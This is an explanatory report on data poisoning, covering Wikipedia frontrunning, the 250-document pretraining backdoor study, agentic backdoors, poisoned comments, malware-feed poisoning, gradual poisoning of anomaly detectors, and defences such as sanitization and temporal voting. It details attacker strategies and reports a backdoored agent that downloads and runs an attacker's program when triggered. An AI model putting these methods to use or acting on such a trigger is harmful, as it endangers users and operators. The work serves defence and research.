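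In what Carlini and colleagues call a frontrunning attack, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it into a snapshot. The attacker must know when Wikipedia will copy the article, which is easy to predict because it copies articles in order of ID number at a steady pace. The attacker adds the time the last snapshot took to reach the article to the start time of the next one. Most of the researchers' predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

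They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors undo changes, and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers describe 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but this assumes the attacker tries to edit every article. An attacker who wanted 250 altered articles would need about 3,850 well-timed edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts or addresses before then. The researchers made no edits, so nobody has tested the estimate in practice.

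### What dataset maintainers have changed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes with any change to the file. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. By the time the paper appeared at a 2024 security conference, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, had added hashes, and the most popular download program could check them.

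The check is optional, and many users have a reason to skip it. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash without any attack. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would discard nearly two thirds of the pictures still available. Three new datasets came out without hashes after the researchers first published their warning.

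For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that it adopted either suggestion.

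### The 250-document study

Carlini and colleagues showed how to get poison into a dataset. Another question is how much poison an attacker needs to affect a language model. Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining, a language model's first stage of training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text.

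Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger.

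The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success depended on the poisoning rate.

| Model parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
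| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. The clean text also probably never contains the trigger, so it can't teach the model to respond normally to it. The same seemed to be true of malicious chatbot votes, which ordinary feedback on other subjects did little to dilute.

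The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the attacker poisoned the smaller dataset used to fine-tune a finished model, so that it would comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This second test did involve harmful behaviour, but the attacker had access to fine-tuning data, which companies usually collect privately.

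The study's pretraining tests covered only gibberish and a change of language, so they don't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot help with a crime. Both behaviours are easy to recognise and perhaps easy to learn. The study also left open whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest in use. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would use nearly 60 times as much text as that model received, whereas the amounts of text tested in the study covered only about a 20-fold range.

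No independent group seems to have repeated the full experiment. The closest follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) by Hu, Hu and colleagues, some of whom are also at Anthropic. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made a model download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a victim's machine without the attacker putting it there.

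With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. This is much stronger evidence of danger than gibberish, but 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens is about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in those documents. Larger models were easier to poison, but all three models in the main tests trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether more clean data would have diluted the poison.

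### Getting 250 documents into the training data

An attacker also has to get the poison past the crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many poisoned comments on other people's web pages would get through. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. Without posting anything on the live web, they replaced existing comments in these copies with poisoned ones and ran the pages through a standard set of filters.

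| Stage | Share that gets through | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

Overall, an attempt to poison a page has about a 0.13% chance of getting into the training data. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which they consider feasible for automated software. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who looked only for pages with comments would need to post on about 6,300 pages. The real number would be higher, because some sites require an account and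 moderators delete spam.

But the comments were much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, averaging 37.5 words compared with 1,680 tokens. If a comment is about 50 tokens, 250 comments contain only 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough to create a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues found that poisoned advertisements wouldn't work, because the part of the page that the crawler saves doesn't include advertisement text.

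### Shared malware feeds

Antivirus companies need millions of examples of both harmful and harmless programs. They get many from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and dozens of antivirus engines classify it.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a clean-label attack on classifiers that learn from these files and verdicts. The attacker adds an unusual combination of features, such as a certain number of sections in the file, to harmless programs and uploads them. The engines correctly label them as harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the combination with harmless programs. The attacker then adds the same combination to malware to get the classifier to label it harmless.

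The attacker chooses the features using SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature pushes a classifier towards one verdict or the other. In one version of the attack, the attacker picks influential features and gives them values that the classifier has little evidence about. In another, the attacker copies a combination of values that many harmless programs already share, which makes the poisoned files harder to pick out.

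The researchers tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training files. When the attacker could change any of the 2,351 features that the classifier used, poisoning 1% of the files (6,000) made the classifier miss more than 97% of marked malware that it had previously caught. A real attacker has fewer options, because changing a program carelessly can break it. When the attack used only the 17 features that the researchers' tool could safely edit, a decision-tree classifier still caught 56% of marked malware under the stronger version of the attack and 83% under the stealthier one.

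Hiding the poison therefore made the attack much weaker, though a criminal with thousands of victims might be satisfied if one infected file in six got through. An anomaly detector found all 6,000 poisoned files from the stronger attack, while also flagging about 11,500 unpoisoned ones, but it found only 204 from the stealthier attack. The attack also doesn't work with every program. The harmless programs that the tool could mark kept their correct labels, but only about two thirds of the marked malware still functioned.

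### Copied verdicts

The engines' verdicts, which Severi and colleagues assumed were correct, can also be wrong, and antivirus companies sometimes copy each other's mistakes. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, describes an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files, and VirusTotal received a report that Kaspersky's product had flagged them as malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had flagged them too. A rival company, Dr.Web, said it had sent a testing laboratory some slightly modified harmless files and openly described them as clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half did a week later.

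No model learns from a verdict copied into a blocklist, so the copying becomes a route for data poisoning only when another company trains a classifier on the engines' combined verdicts. Fourteen matching verdicts may then all come from one source, as can happen when crowd workers consult the same chatbot. The EMBER dataset counts a file as malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it, a threshold that would have kept out the ten files in the 2010 experiment.

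In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of tricking rivals' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into treating harmless files as malware, mostly between 2009 and 2013 (Dark Reading, *Reuters: Kaspersky Denies Sabotaging Competitors' AV*, 2015). According to KrebsOnSecurity, the former employees said that staff had studied the rivals' software to work out how to fool it.

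Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said its 2010 experiment involved only 20 harmless files and that it had published the results. It also said it was itself a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several companies. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a competitor, doubted the accusation and questioned its timing.

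ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that AVG and Microsoft had also noticed a campaign to create false alarms but never named a culprit. So somebody was probably planting files, but the public evidence doesn't establish who. The accounts describe products blocking harmless files, but don't show that any company's machine-learning model learned the false verdicts.

### "Our dataset is too large to poison"

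An operator with billions of training examples may think that no outsider could meaningfully affect the model. This assumes that outsiders can supply only a tiny share of the data, that a tiny share has little effect, that adding clean data reduces the effect further, and that filters remove most of the remaining poisoned data.

Outsiders can probably supply only a tiny share of a whole web crawl, but developers don't always train on all of it. Some early language models learned mostly or entirely from Wikipedia, and many smaller image datasets are subsets of larger ones. A bigger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to post.

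How much data an attacker must poison depends on the goal. A tiny share was enough to mislabel one picture and to plant a gibberish backdoor, but making a model worse at everything may take much more. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this general damage as a function of the poisoning rate. It finds that larger models are more sensitive to a given rate, so size isn't a safeguard there either, but it doesn't suggest that a few hundred documents would be enough.

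Extra clean data does little to counter a trigger that appears only in the poison, but it may counter a bias on a subject that honest text also covers, such as how Boeing compares with Airbus. Graf and colleagues trained models on poison that favoured one company over another, and kept the poisoning rate fixed as the models and their training data grew. The larger models therefore received many more poisoned examples, yet the bias after pretraining stayed roughly the same. This may mean that the rate matters when honest text covers the same subject as the poison, though the bias may also have reached its maximum at the higher rates.

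Filters remove most planted comments, but an attacker can compensate by posting more. The filters in that study checked whether a page looked well written, not whether it was true, and poisoned comments got through almost as often as ordinary ones (5.5% against 7.2%). Having a language model rewrite the pages before training removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. Opponents of AI who want to poison training data disagree about whether it will work. In the online discussions that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined, they claimed in 11 threads that the output of poisoning tools gets past training-data filters, and in 16 threads they expected the filters to remove it.

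Severi and colleagues never varied the size of the clean dataset, so their results don't show whether a larger one would better protect an antivirus company. If the attack needs a fixed share of the training files, such as 1%, an attacker would have to upload 500,000 files to poison a set of 50 million, and somebody would probably notice. If it needs a fixed number, and 6,000 files would work just as well among 50 million, the company's extra data gives it no protection.

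## Gradual poisoning of a system that keeps learning

A spam filter that retrains every week gives an attacker many chances to poison it, whereas most of the attacks described so far put one batch of poison into one training set. The attacker can send a little poison, check whether the filter has changed, and adjust the next batch. Each batch can also stay close to what the current model treats as normal, even if the attacker's goal is far from it.

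Retraining helps the defender too. When old data drops out of the training set, so does the old poison, and the attacker has to keep sending more to maintain the effect. A simple model of an anomaly detector makes it possible to calculate how much each side gains.

### A detector with a moving centre

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything too different from it. One of the simplest kinds represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point. It uses the average of past points as its centre, accepts any new point within a distance *r* of that centre and rejects the rest. Each accepted point then becomes part of the average.

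Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies 3*r* from the centre, which means moving the centre by 2*r*. The detector would reject the exploit now, so the attacker sends harmless points exactly *r* from the centre, in the direction of the exploit. Each time the detector accepts a point, its centre moves slightly, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out.

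The number of points needed depends on how much weight the detector gives to new data. Suppose it starts with *n* = 1,000 honest points and, for now, all new points come from the attacker. If the detector never forgets, every point counts equally. The first attack point then moves the centre by about *r*/1,000, but the thousandth moves it by only *r*/2,000. Moving the centre by *D* times the radius takes about

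*n*(e^*D* − 1) points

If each new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/*n*, older points gradually lose influence. Every attack point moves the centre by *r*/*n*, so the attacker needs only *nD* points.

| Distance the centre has to move | Attack points if the detector never forgets | Attack points with a fixed weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | About 200 | 180 |
| *r* | About 1,700 | 1,000 |
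| 2*r* | About 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5*r* | About 147,000 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph analysed the detector that never discards old data in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, pointed out that such a detector can't keep up with real changes in traffic, and derived the result for a fixed weight. They also considered detectors in which each new point replaces either a random old point or the most similar one. Neither rule helped much when the points had many features. Their analysis assumes that the attacker knows the detector's current centre and can place points exactly where they want.

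Attackers need several rounds because the detector accepts only points within *r* of its current centre. If it retrains in batches, each batch moves the centre by less than *r*, however many points it contains, so moving it by 2*r* takes at least three retrainings. If the detector never discards old data, this shift takes 26,000 attack points over three retrainings, about 8,300 over ten, and about 6,700 over a year of weekly retraining. Adding rounds greatly reduces the number of points needed at first, but makes little difference beyond a few dozen rounds.

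### Adding honest traffic

Honest users normally keep sending points too, and these pull the centre back. Suppose a share *q* of new points comes from the attacker and the centre has moved a distance *d*. Each attack point pushes the centre outwards by *r*/*n*. Honest points still lie, on average, at the original centre, so each one pulls it back by *d*/*n*. The two effects balance when *qr* = (1 − *q*)*d*, which gives

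*d* = *qr* / (1 − *q*)

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.11*r*, however long the attack lasts. With half the traffic, the formula gives *r*. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the one for a detector that never forgets, because it puts a fixed limit on the attack instead of only slowing it.

The limit is the same for both kinds of detector, as long as honest traffic keeps arriving and the detector accepts it. Forgetting changes only how fast the centre moves. In the next table, the attacker sends 10% of new points until the shift reaches 90% of its limit, and then stops.

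| Detector | New points until the shift reaches 90% of its limit | Honest points needed to undo 90% of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1/1,000 | About 2,600 | About 2,300 |
| Never forgets | About 11,900 | About 116,000 |

The detector that never forgets old points takes over four times as long to poison as one that forgets them, but about 50 times as long to recover. By the end of the attack, its average includes nearly 13,000 points, so each legitimate point added afterwards does little to correct it.

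The attacker's influence depends on their share of the data at the time of the attack, not over the whole year. If each new point has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, then 1,000 attack points in a row move the centre by *r*. The same 1,000 points spread evenly among 9,000 honest ones move it by no more than about 0.11*r*. An attacker could wait for a quiet hour at night, poison the detector and send the exploit before morning traffic pulls the centre back. An operator who limits how much anyone can contribute per day may therefore need an hourly limit as well.

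### When the detector rejects honest points

The formula no longer applies once the centre has moved so far that the detector starts rejecting honest points. The rejected points can't pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted points rises.

If a detector uses a single measurement and honest points are spread evenly up to 0.5*r* on either side of the original centre, an attacker with less than a third of the traffic can't move the centre as far as 0.5*r*. The detector therefore keeps accepting all honest points. An attacker with more than a third moves the centre past 0.5*r*, and the detector starts rejecting the honest points on the far side. Those points pull the centre back most strongly, so the pull weakens as the detector loses them, and the centre keeps moving away. Beyond 1.5*r*, the detector rejects every honest point and learns only from the attacker.

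Kloft and Laskov propose stopping gradual poisoning by monitoring false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a set fraction of honest points, the operator restores an earlier safe version and turns off learning for a while. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and estimating the false alarm rate before the detector trains on that data. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the operator knows which points are honest. An attacker might also trigger the safeguard on purpose, because a detector that stops learning gradually goes out of date.

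The researchers tested their results on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. Their detector compared requests by the three-character sequences they contained. To build an attack point, the researchers joined pieces of ordinary requests in the right proportions and hid them in a part of the request that servers are supposed to ignore. The resulting requests were long, and an operator might notice that.

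When the attacker sent all the new traffic, they needed to replace at most 35% of the detector's 250 stored requests to get each exploit through. When there was honest traffic too, the attacker had to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests, depending on the exploit. For an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

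These exploits were easy to get past the detector because they lay just outside the accepted region. The centre had to move by no more than 0.18*r*, a distance at which never forgetting gives almost no protection, as the first row of the earlier table shows. To supply 15% of the traffic, an attacker would need to send about 180 requests a day to a site with 1,000 honest ones, but 1.8 million to a site with 10 million. Kloft and Laskov expect that having to send so much traffic will deter attackers from highly visible sites, which leaves small ones exposed.

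### Slow poisoning of a network detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for floods of malicious traffic on a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It treats those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

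The attacker prepares for a flood along one route by sending varying amounts of junk traffic there. The traffic on that route then varies so much that PCA includes this variation among the main patterns. When the flood comes, it fits a pattern the detector has learned to treat as normal.

A sudden burst of junk could set off an alarm, so the researchers also tested a slower attack called Boiling Frog. The detector retrained every week, and the attacker increased the junk by a fixed percentage each time. Huang and colleagues report results for weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. Because the increases compound, after 20 weekly increases of 15% the attacker sends about 16 times as much junk as at the start, compared with 1.2 times for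 increases of 1%.

The researchers also built a more robust detector, called Antidote, which finds the main patterns with a version of PCA that is less sensitive to contaminated data. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a test on data from Abilene, a US backbone network. With 10% junk traffic in a single round of training, the original detector became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while Antidote was only slightly affected. This suggests that the choice of learning method can matter as much as the retraining schedule. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) makes a similar case for autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal data. It examines autoencoder-based detectors that retrain on readings from industrial plants.

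### Planning several steps ahead

An attacker who can see the effect of each step doesn't have to follow a fixed schedule. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle while the road ahead is partly unknown. In their setting, the attacker intercepts each training item before it reaches the model, alters it and then observes the updated model. At each step the attacker pays

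λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the item was altered)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker tries to keep the total low over the whole attack, with later steps counting for less. They don't know which items will arrive next, so they guess from the ones they have already seen, plan a series of changes, make only the first and then plan again.

In one test, the model was learning the centres of two groups of points, at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted it to learn −3 and +3 instead. The table shows the total cost over 500 steps.

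| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Considers only the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future items | 1,256 |

An attacker that planned ahead did nearly as well as one that knew the future, while one that considered only the current step did barely better than doing nothing. To the short-sighted attacker, a big change to one item seems too large to be worthwhile, even though the shifted model stays useful for many steps afterwards. The short-sighted attacker also did poorly in tests on ten real data streams. The planner matched the attacker that knew the future on the seven streams where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did worse on the other three, where limits on computing time kept it to 20 steps.

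The best attackers made large changes early to move the model quickly, then small ones to hold it in place, which is the opposite of Boiling Frog. This worked because nothing in the tests rejected strange items. The attacker in the moving-centre model also pushes as hard as the radius allows from the first point. Attackers therefore poison slowly to get past screening, and they have little reason to be gradual when their items go straight into training.

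These experiments gave the attacker much more power than an outsider usually has. An outsider can add ratings to a shop's data but can't rewrite everyone else's, and most operators don't publish their model after every update. The models were also very simple, yet planning 300 steps took up to 24 hours of computing. The results are better evidence of the value of feedback and planning than of what an attacker could do to a large deployed system.

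### Limiting an attack by time

An operator who can't limit how many items an attacker contributes may still be able to limit how many months of data the attacker affects. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by its *earliness*, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its *duration*, which is how long it lasted. If collection ends in December and the poison dates from March to May, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three, counting the first and last months.

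Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model for each period and takes a vote among the most recent ones. Suppose an operator trains one model on each month's data and uses the latest 24. An attack that began 11 months ago can affect at most 11 models, even if the attacker added millions of items in those months. If all 24 models would otherwise have given the right answer, the 13 older ones still outvote the poisoned ones. If the unpoisoned models disagree, a shorter attack can change the result. The operator can use the votes to calculate how long an attack would have to last to change each prediction.

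A short attack can also corrupt more votes when each model trains on more months of data. If every model used the latest 12 months instead of one, each month's data would go into 12 models, and a one-month attack could corrupt half of the 24 votes.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 one-month models, they could guarantee the answer for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. These guarantees are mathematical and hold against any attack within the time limit. The method requires little extra training, because an operator who already retrains every month can keep the old models.

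It gives no guarantee against an attacker who keeps going for longer, and it relies on accurate dates. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't backdate their data, which seems reasonable when a company records the arrival time itself. The assumption is less safe for scraped data. In a split-view attack, the attacker's picture is newer than the web address it sits at, so a developer who dated the picture by when the dataset's maintainer listed that address would place it before the attack began. Using the download date would avoid this.

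### Models that learn one task after another

Researchers have recently turned to continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks, often without keeping the data from earlier ones. Researchers disagree about whether this makes poisoning easier or harder. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes these models as more resistant to traditional poisoning because they keep changing. It lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research.

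*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) is more pessimistic. It concludes that most standard defenses don't suit continual learning because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. An attacker who supplies the data for one task may control most of what the model is learning at that moment, even if that task is a tiny part of its training overall. The two views are compatible, as with the moving centre, where a burst of poison had a much larger effect than the same amount spread out, but the effect faded once clean data returned.

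*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how many tasks they can poison, how much they can alter each one, and whether their changes push in a consistent direction or only add noise. A consistent direction also matters in the moving-centre model, because attack points scattered in all directions would cancel each other out.

### Adapting to real change

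A system that resists planted change also tends to resist real change. In the moving-centre model, if honest traffic drifts steadily, the centre trails behind it, and the detector keeps accepting typical honest points only while the gap is smaller than *r*. With a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the fastest drift the detector can follow is *r* per 1,000 points, which is also the fastest that an attacker who sends all the new points can move the centre. Reducing the weight to 1/10,000 makes the attack take ten times as long, but the detector can then follow drift only a tenth as fast. Changing the weight does not affect the limit of *qr* / (1 − *q*), so an operator who wants to lower that limit has to reduce the attacker's share of the data.

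Sudden changes are even harder to handle. If a company installs new software and its normal traffic jumps by 3*r* overnight, the detector rejects nearly all of the new traffic and never learns from it, so someone has to reset it by hand.

The HuffPost headlines show how much the drop in performance from using older data can vary within one system. The table compares single models trained on the latest month with single models trained on the latest 12 months, all without poisoning.

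| Category | Accuracy with the latest month | Accuracy with the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on world news fell by more than half. World news changes quickly, so training on older headlines led to errors. For travel and college, the number of examples mattered more than how recent they were. An operator could therefore keep training examples longer for some categories than for others, but the quickly changing categories, where examples are dropped sooner, would then be easier to poison.

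Voting has a similar drawback. Twenty-four monthly models can withstand 11 months of poisoned data because 13 clean models outvote 11 poisoned ones. If the older models all give an answer that is no longer correct, the new answer may also need 13 months of data to win the vote. That delay may be acceptable for travel headlines, but a spam filter would let through a new kind of spam for over a year.

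## Screening contributions before the model learns from them

Sanitization means removing or down-weighting suspicious training data before the model learns from it. An operator can judge a contribution by who sent it, by what it does to the model or by how it looks. Each kind of check stops some attacks, but an attacker who knows about a check can often design data that passes it. An operator can also train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. This limits the damage without judging individual contributions, but it can greatly reduce accuracy.

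### Caps and decaying weights

The simplest precaution is to limit how much training data any one party can supply. Bursztein advises operators to make sure a small group of users or internet addresses can't account for a large fraction of it. Operators can set a fixed cap or give each further report from the same account less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, an account's reports together never count as more than two. A gentler rule gives the *n*th report a weight of 1/*n*, so that 100 reports count as about five.

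A cap on each account's daily votes means the attacker needs more accounts. If each account can cast ten votes a day, casting 30,000 false "not spam" votes a day takes 3,000 accounts. Bursztein says that rate limits across the industry are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. He was writing about limits on testing spam against a filter, but limits on votes create the same demand. Hijacked accounts are also plentiful. At ten votes each, the 1.1 million suspected accounts in the vote gaming study could cast 11 million votes a day.

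Caps also reduce the influence of honest people who report a lot of spam. Limits per internet address restrict honest people even more, because thousands of people on a university or mobile network may share one address. And a cap can't stop an attack in which each account contributes very little, such as the campaign in which fans each changed one playlist.

### Testing what a message does to the filter

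Reject On Negative Impact, the test that caught every dictionary attack message, measures harm directly. Nelson and colleagues ran it on each new message as follows:

1. **Draw two small samples** from the mail already available for training: 20 messages to train on and 50 to test on.
2. **Train two filters**, one on the 20 messages and one on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. **Compare their mistakes** on the 50 test messages.
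4. **Repeat with new samples** until there are five results, average them, and reject the message if it does too much harm.

The training sample is tiny so that one message can make a measurable difference. In a set of 10,000, it would hardly change anything.

Nelson and colleagues tested this screening on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages on average, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4 errors. Any threshold between those figures separates the two groups perfectly. But they call the experiment preliminary, and zero false alarms among 120 messages is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 2.5%.

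The test fails against focused attacks because the damage falls on a message that hasn't arrived yet. If none of the 50 test messages mentions the Heron project, a spam message that turns "heron" into a sign of spam looks harmless. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, make the same objection to a wider group of defenses that measure harm to the attacker's target, which defenders don't know.

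A dictionary attacker could probably also get past the test by splitting the dictionary across messages. A message with only 1,000 of the 90,000 Usenet words would do much less harm on its own. To include every word 101 times, the attacker would have to send 9,090 messages instead of 101, and the extra spam would dilute the effect. In the earlier office example, the score of "heron" would rise to 0.78 instead of 0.91. The test would still be useful because it would force the attacker to send 90 times as many messages, making the attack much easier to spot by volume.

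Screening is harder for large neural networks. A network trained on only 20 pictures learns almost nothing, so the operator would need full-sized training runs. One run on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 took Dey and Islam about 56 minutes. At that speed, one extra run for each picture would take more than five years.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

Testing the whole retrained model takes much less work than testing each item. Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one before relying on it. In a dark launch, both versions process the same live traffic, but only the old version's classifications take effect. The operator can also run the new version on past data or release it to a small share of users.

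He also recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before launch. This guards against slow poisoning better than comparing each version with the previous one. If an attacker shifts the filter slightly every week, each weekly change looks small, but the mistakes on the fixed set accumulate.

Neither check is likely to catch a narrow attack if the operator looks only at totals. In Kaspersky's simulation, the poisoned model quarantined one firm's mail while the usual accuracy figures barely changed. If the firm sends one in every 100,000 legitimate messages, a random test set of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing any of its mail. Live traffic does contain the firm's mail, so an operator who grouped changed verdicts by sender might find that nearly all of that firm's mail had moved to quarantine.

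A change in verdicts after retraining does not prove poisoning, because operators retrain to change the model's behavior. As mail changes, performance on a fixed test set becomes a weaker guide to performance on new messages, so someone has to keep adding examples and checking their labels.

### Removing outliers

The checks so far measure a contribution's source or its effect. Outlier removal examines the contribution itself and discards whatever looks least like the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of each class:

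- Distance from the class average.
- Distance from the class average along the line that joins the two classes' averages, which ignores differences that have nothing to do with the classes.
- Distance from the item's fifth-nearest neighbour.
- How badly a model trained on all the data fits the item.
- How much of the item falls outside the main patterns in the data, much as in the PCA detector for network traffic.

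These defenses stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, so they designed new attacks to get past all five. On a set of 4,137 Enron messages, adding 3% poisoned data (about 124 messages) raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever defense was in use. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

The attacks work partly by placing poisoned items close together. An item with several near-copies has close neighbours, so the neighbour test accepts it. The model is also more likely to fit a cluster than a lone item, and the cluster can become one of the main patterns in the data, which defeats the last two tests. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the two kinds of simple classifier they analysed, any model an attacker could produce with many different poisoned items can also be produced with copies of just two, one in each class. A defender could delete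 exact copies, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make them differ.

Clustering doesn't fool the tests based on class averages, because 3% of the data can't move an average very far. The attacker therefore has to keep the poisoned items within the accepted distance and look for the most harmful ones there. One of the new attacks does this by choosing a bad model first. Training settles where the pushes from all the examples cancel out, so the attacker looks for poisoned items that satisfy

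(total push from clean data) + (total push from poisoned data) = 0

at the chosen bad model. The attack on stored chatbot comparisons balanced pushes in the same way. Choosing the model first also made the search much faster. It took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%, while a more direct search took 286 minutes.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker considerable advantages. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and could choose labels as well as content. Someone who can only send mail can't add poisoned items to the legitimate class. The poisoned "messages" were also just lists of word counts, and the words might not form sentences, so a human reader could find them strange.

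Koh and colleagues found that outlier removal worked better for a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, which the attack barely affected. That dataset has 13,007 pictures with 784 features each, while the Enron set has more features (5,116) than messages. The 1s and 7s are also easy to tell apart, which leaves little room for harmful items that look normal. Outlier removal can therefore be useful, but an operator who has tested it only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it knows little about how well it works.

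An operator who can't find the poisoned pictures can try to clean all of them. Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training picture, then remove it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. This tends to wipe out the faint changes used in many clean-label attacks. Against one such attack, it cut the success rate from 100% to 4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The method doesn't change labels, so it wouldn't stop an attack that alters only the labels.

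### Auditing labels

Label audits look for items whose labels don't fit their content. Dey and Islam tested several audits against FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels, with 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels flipped.

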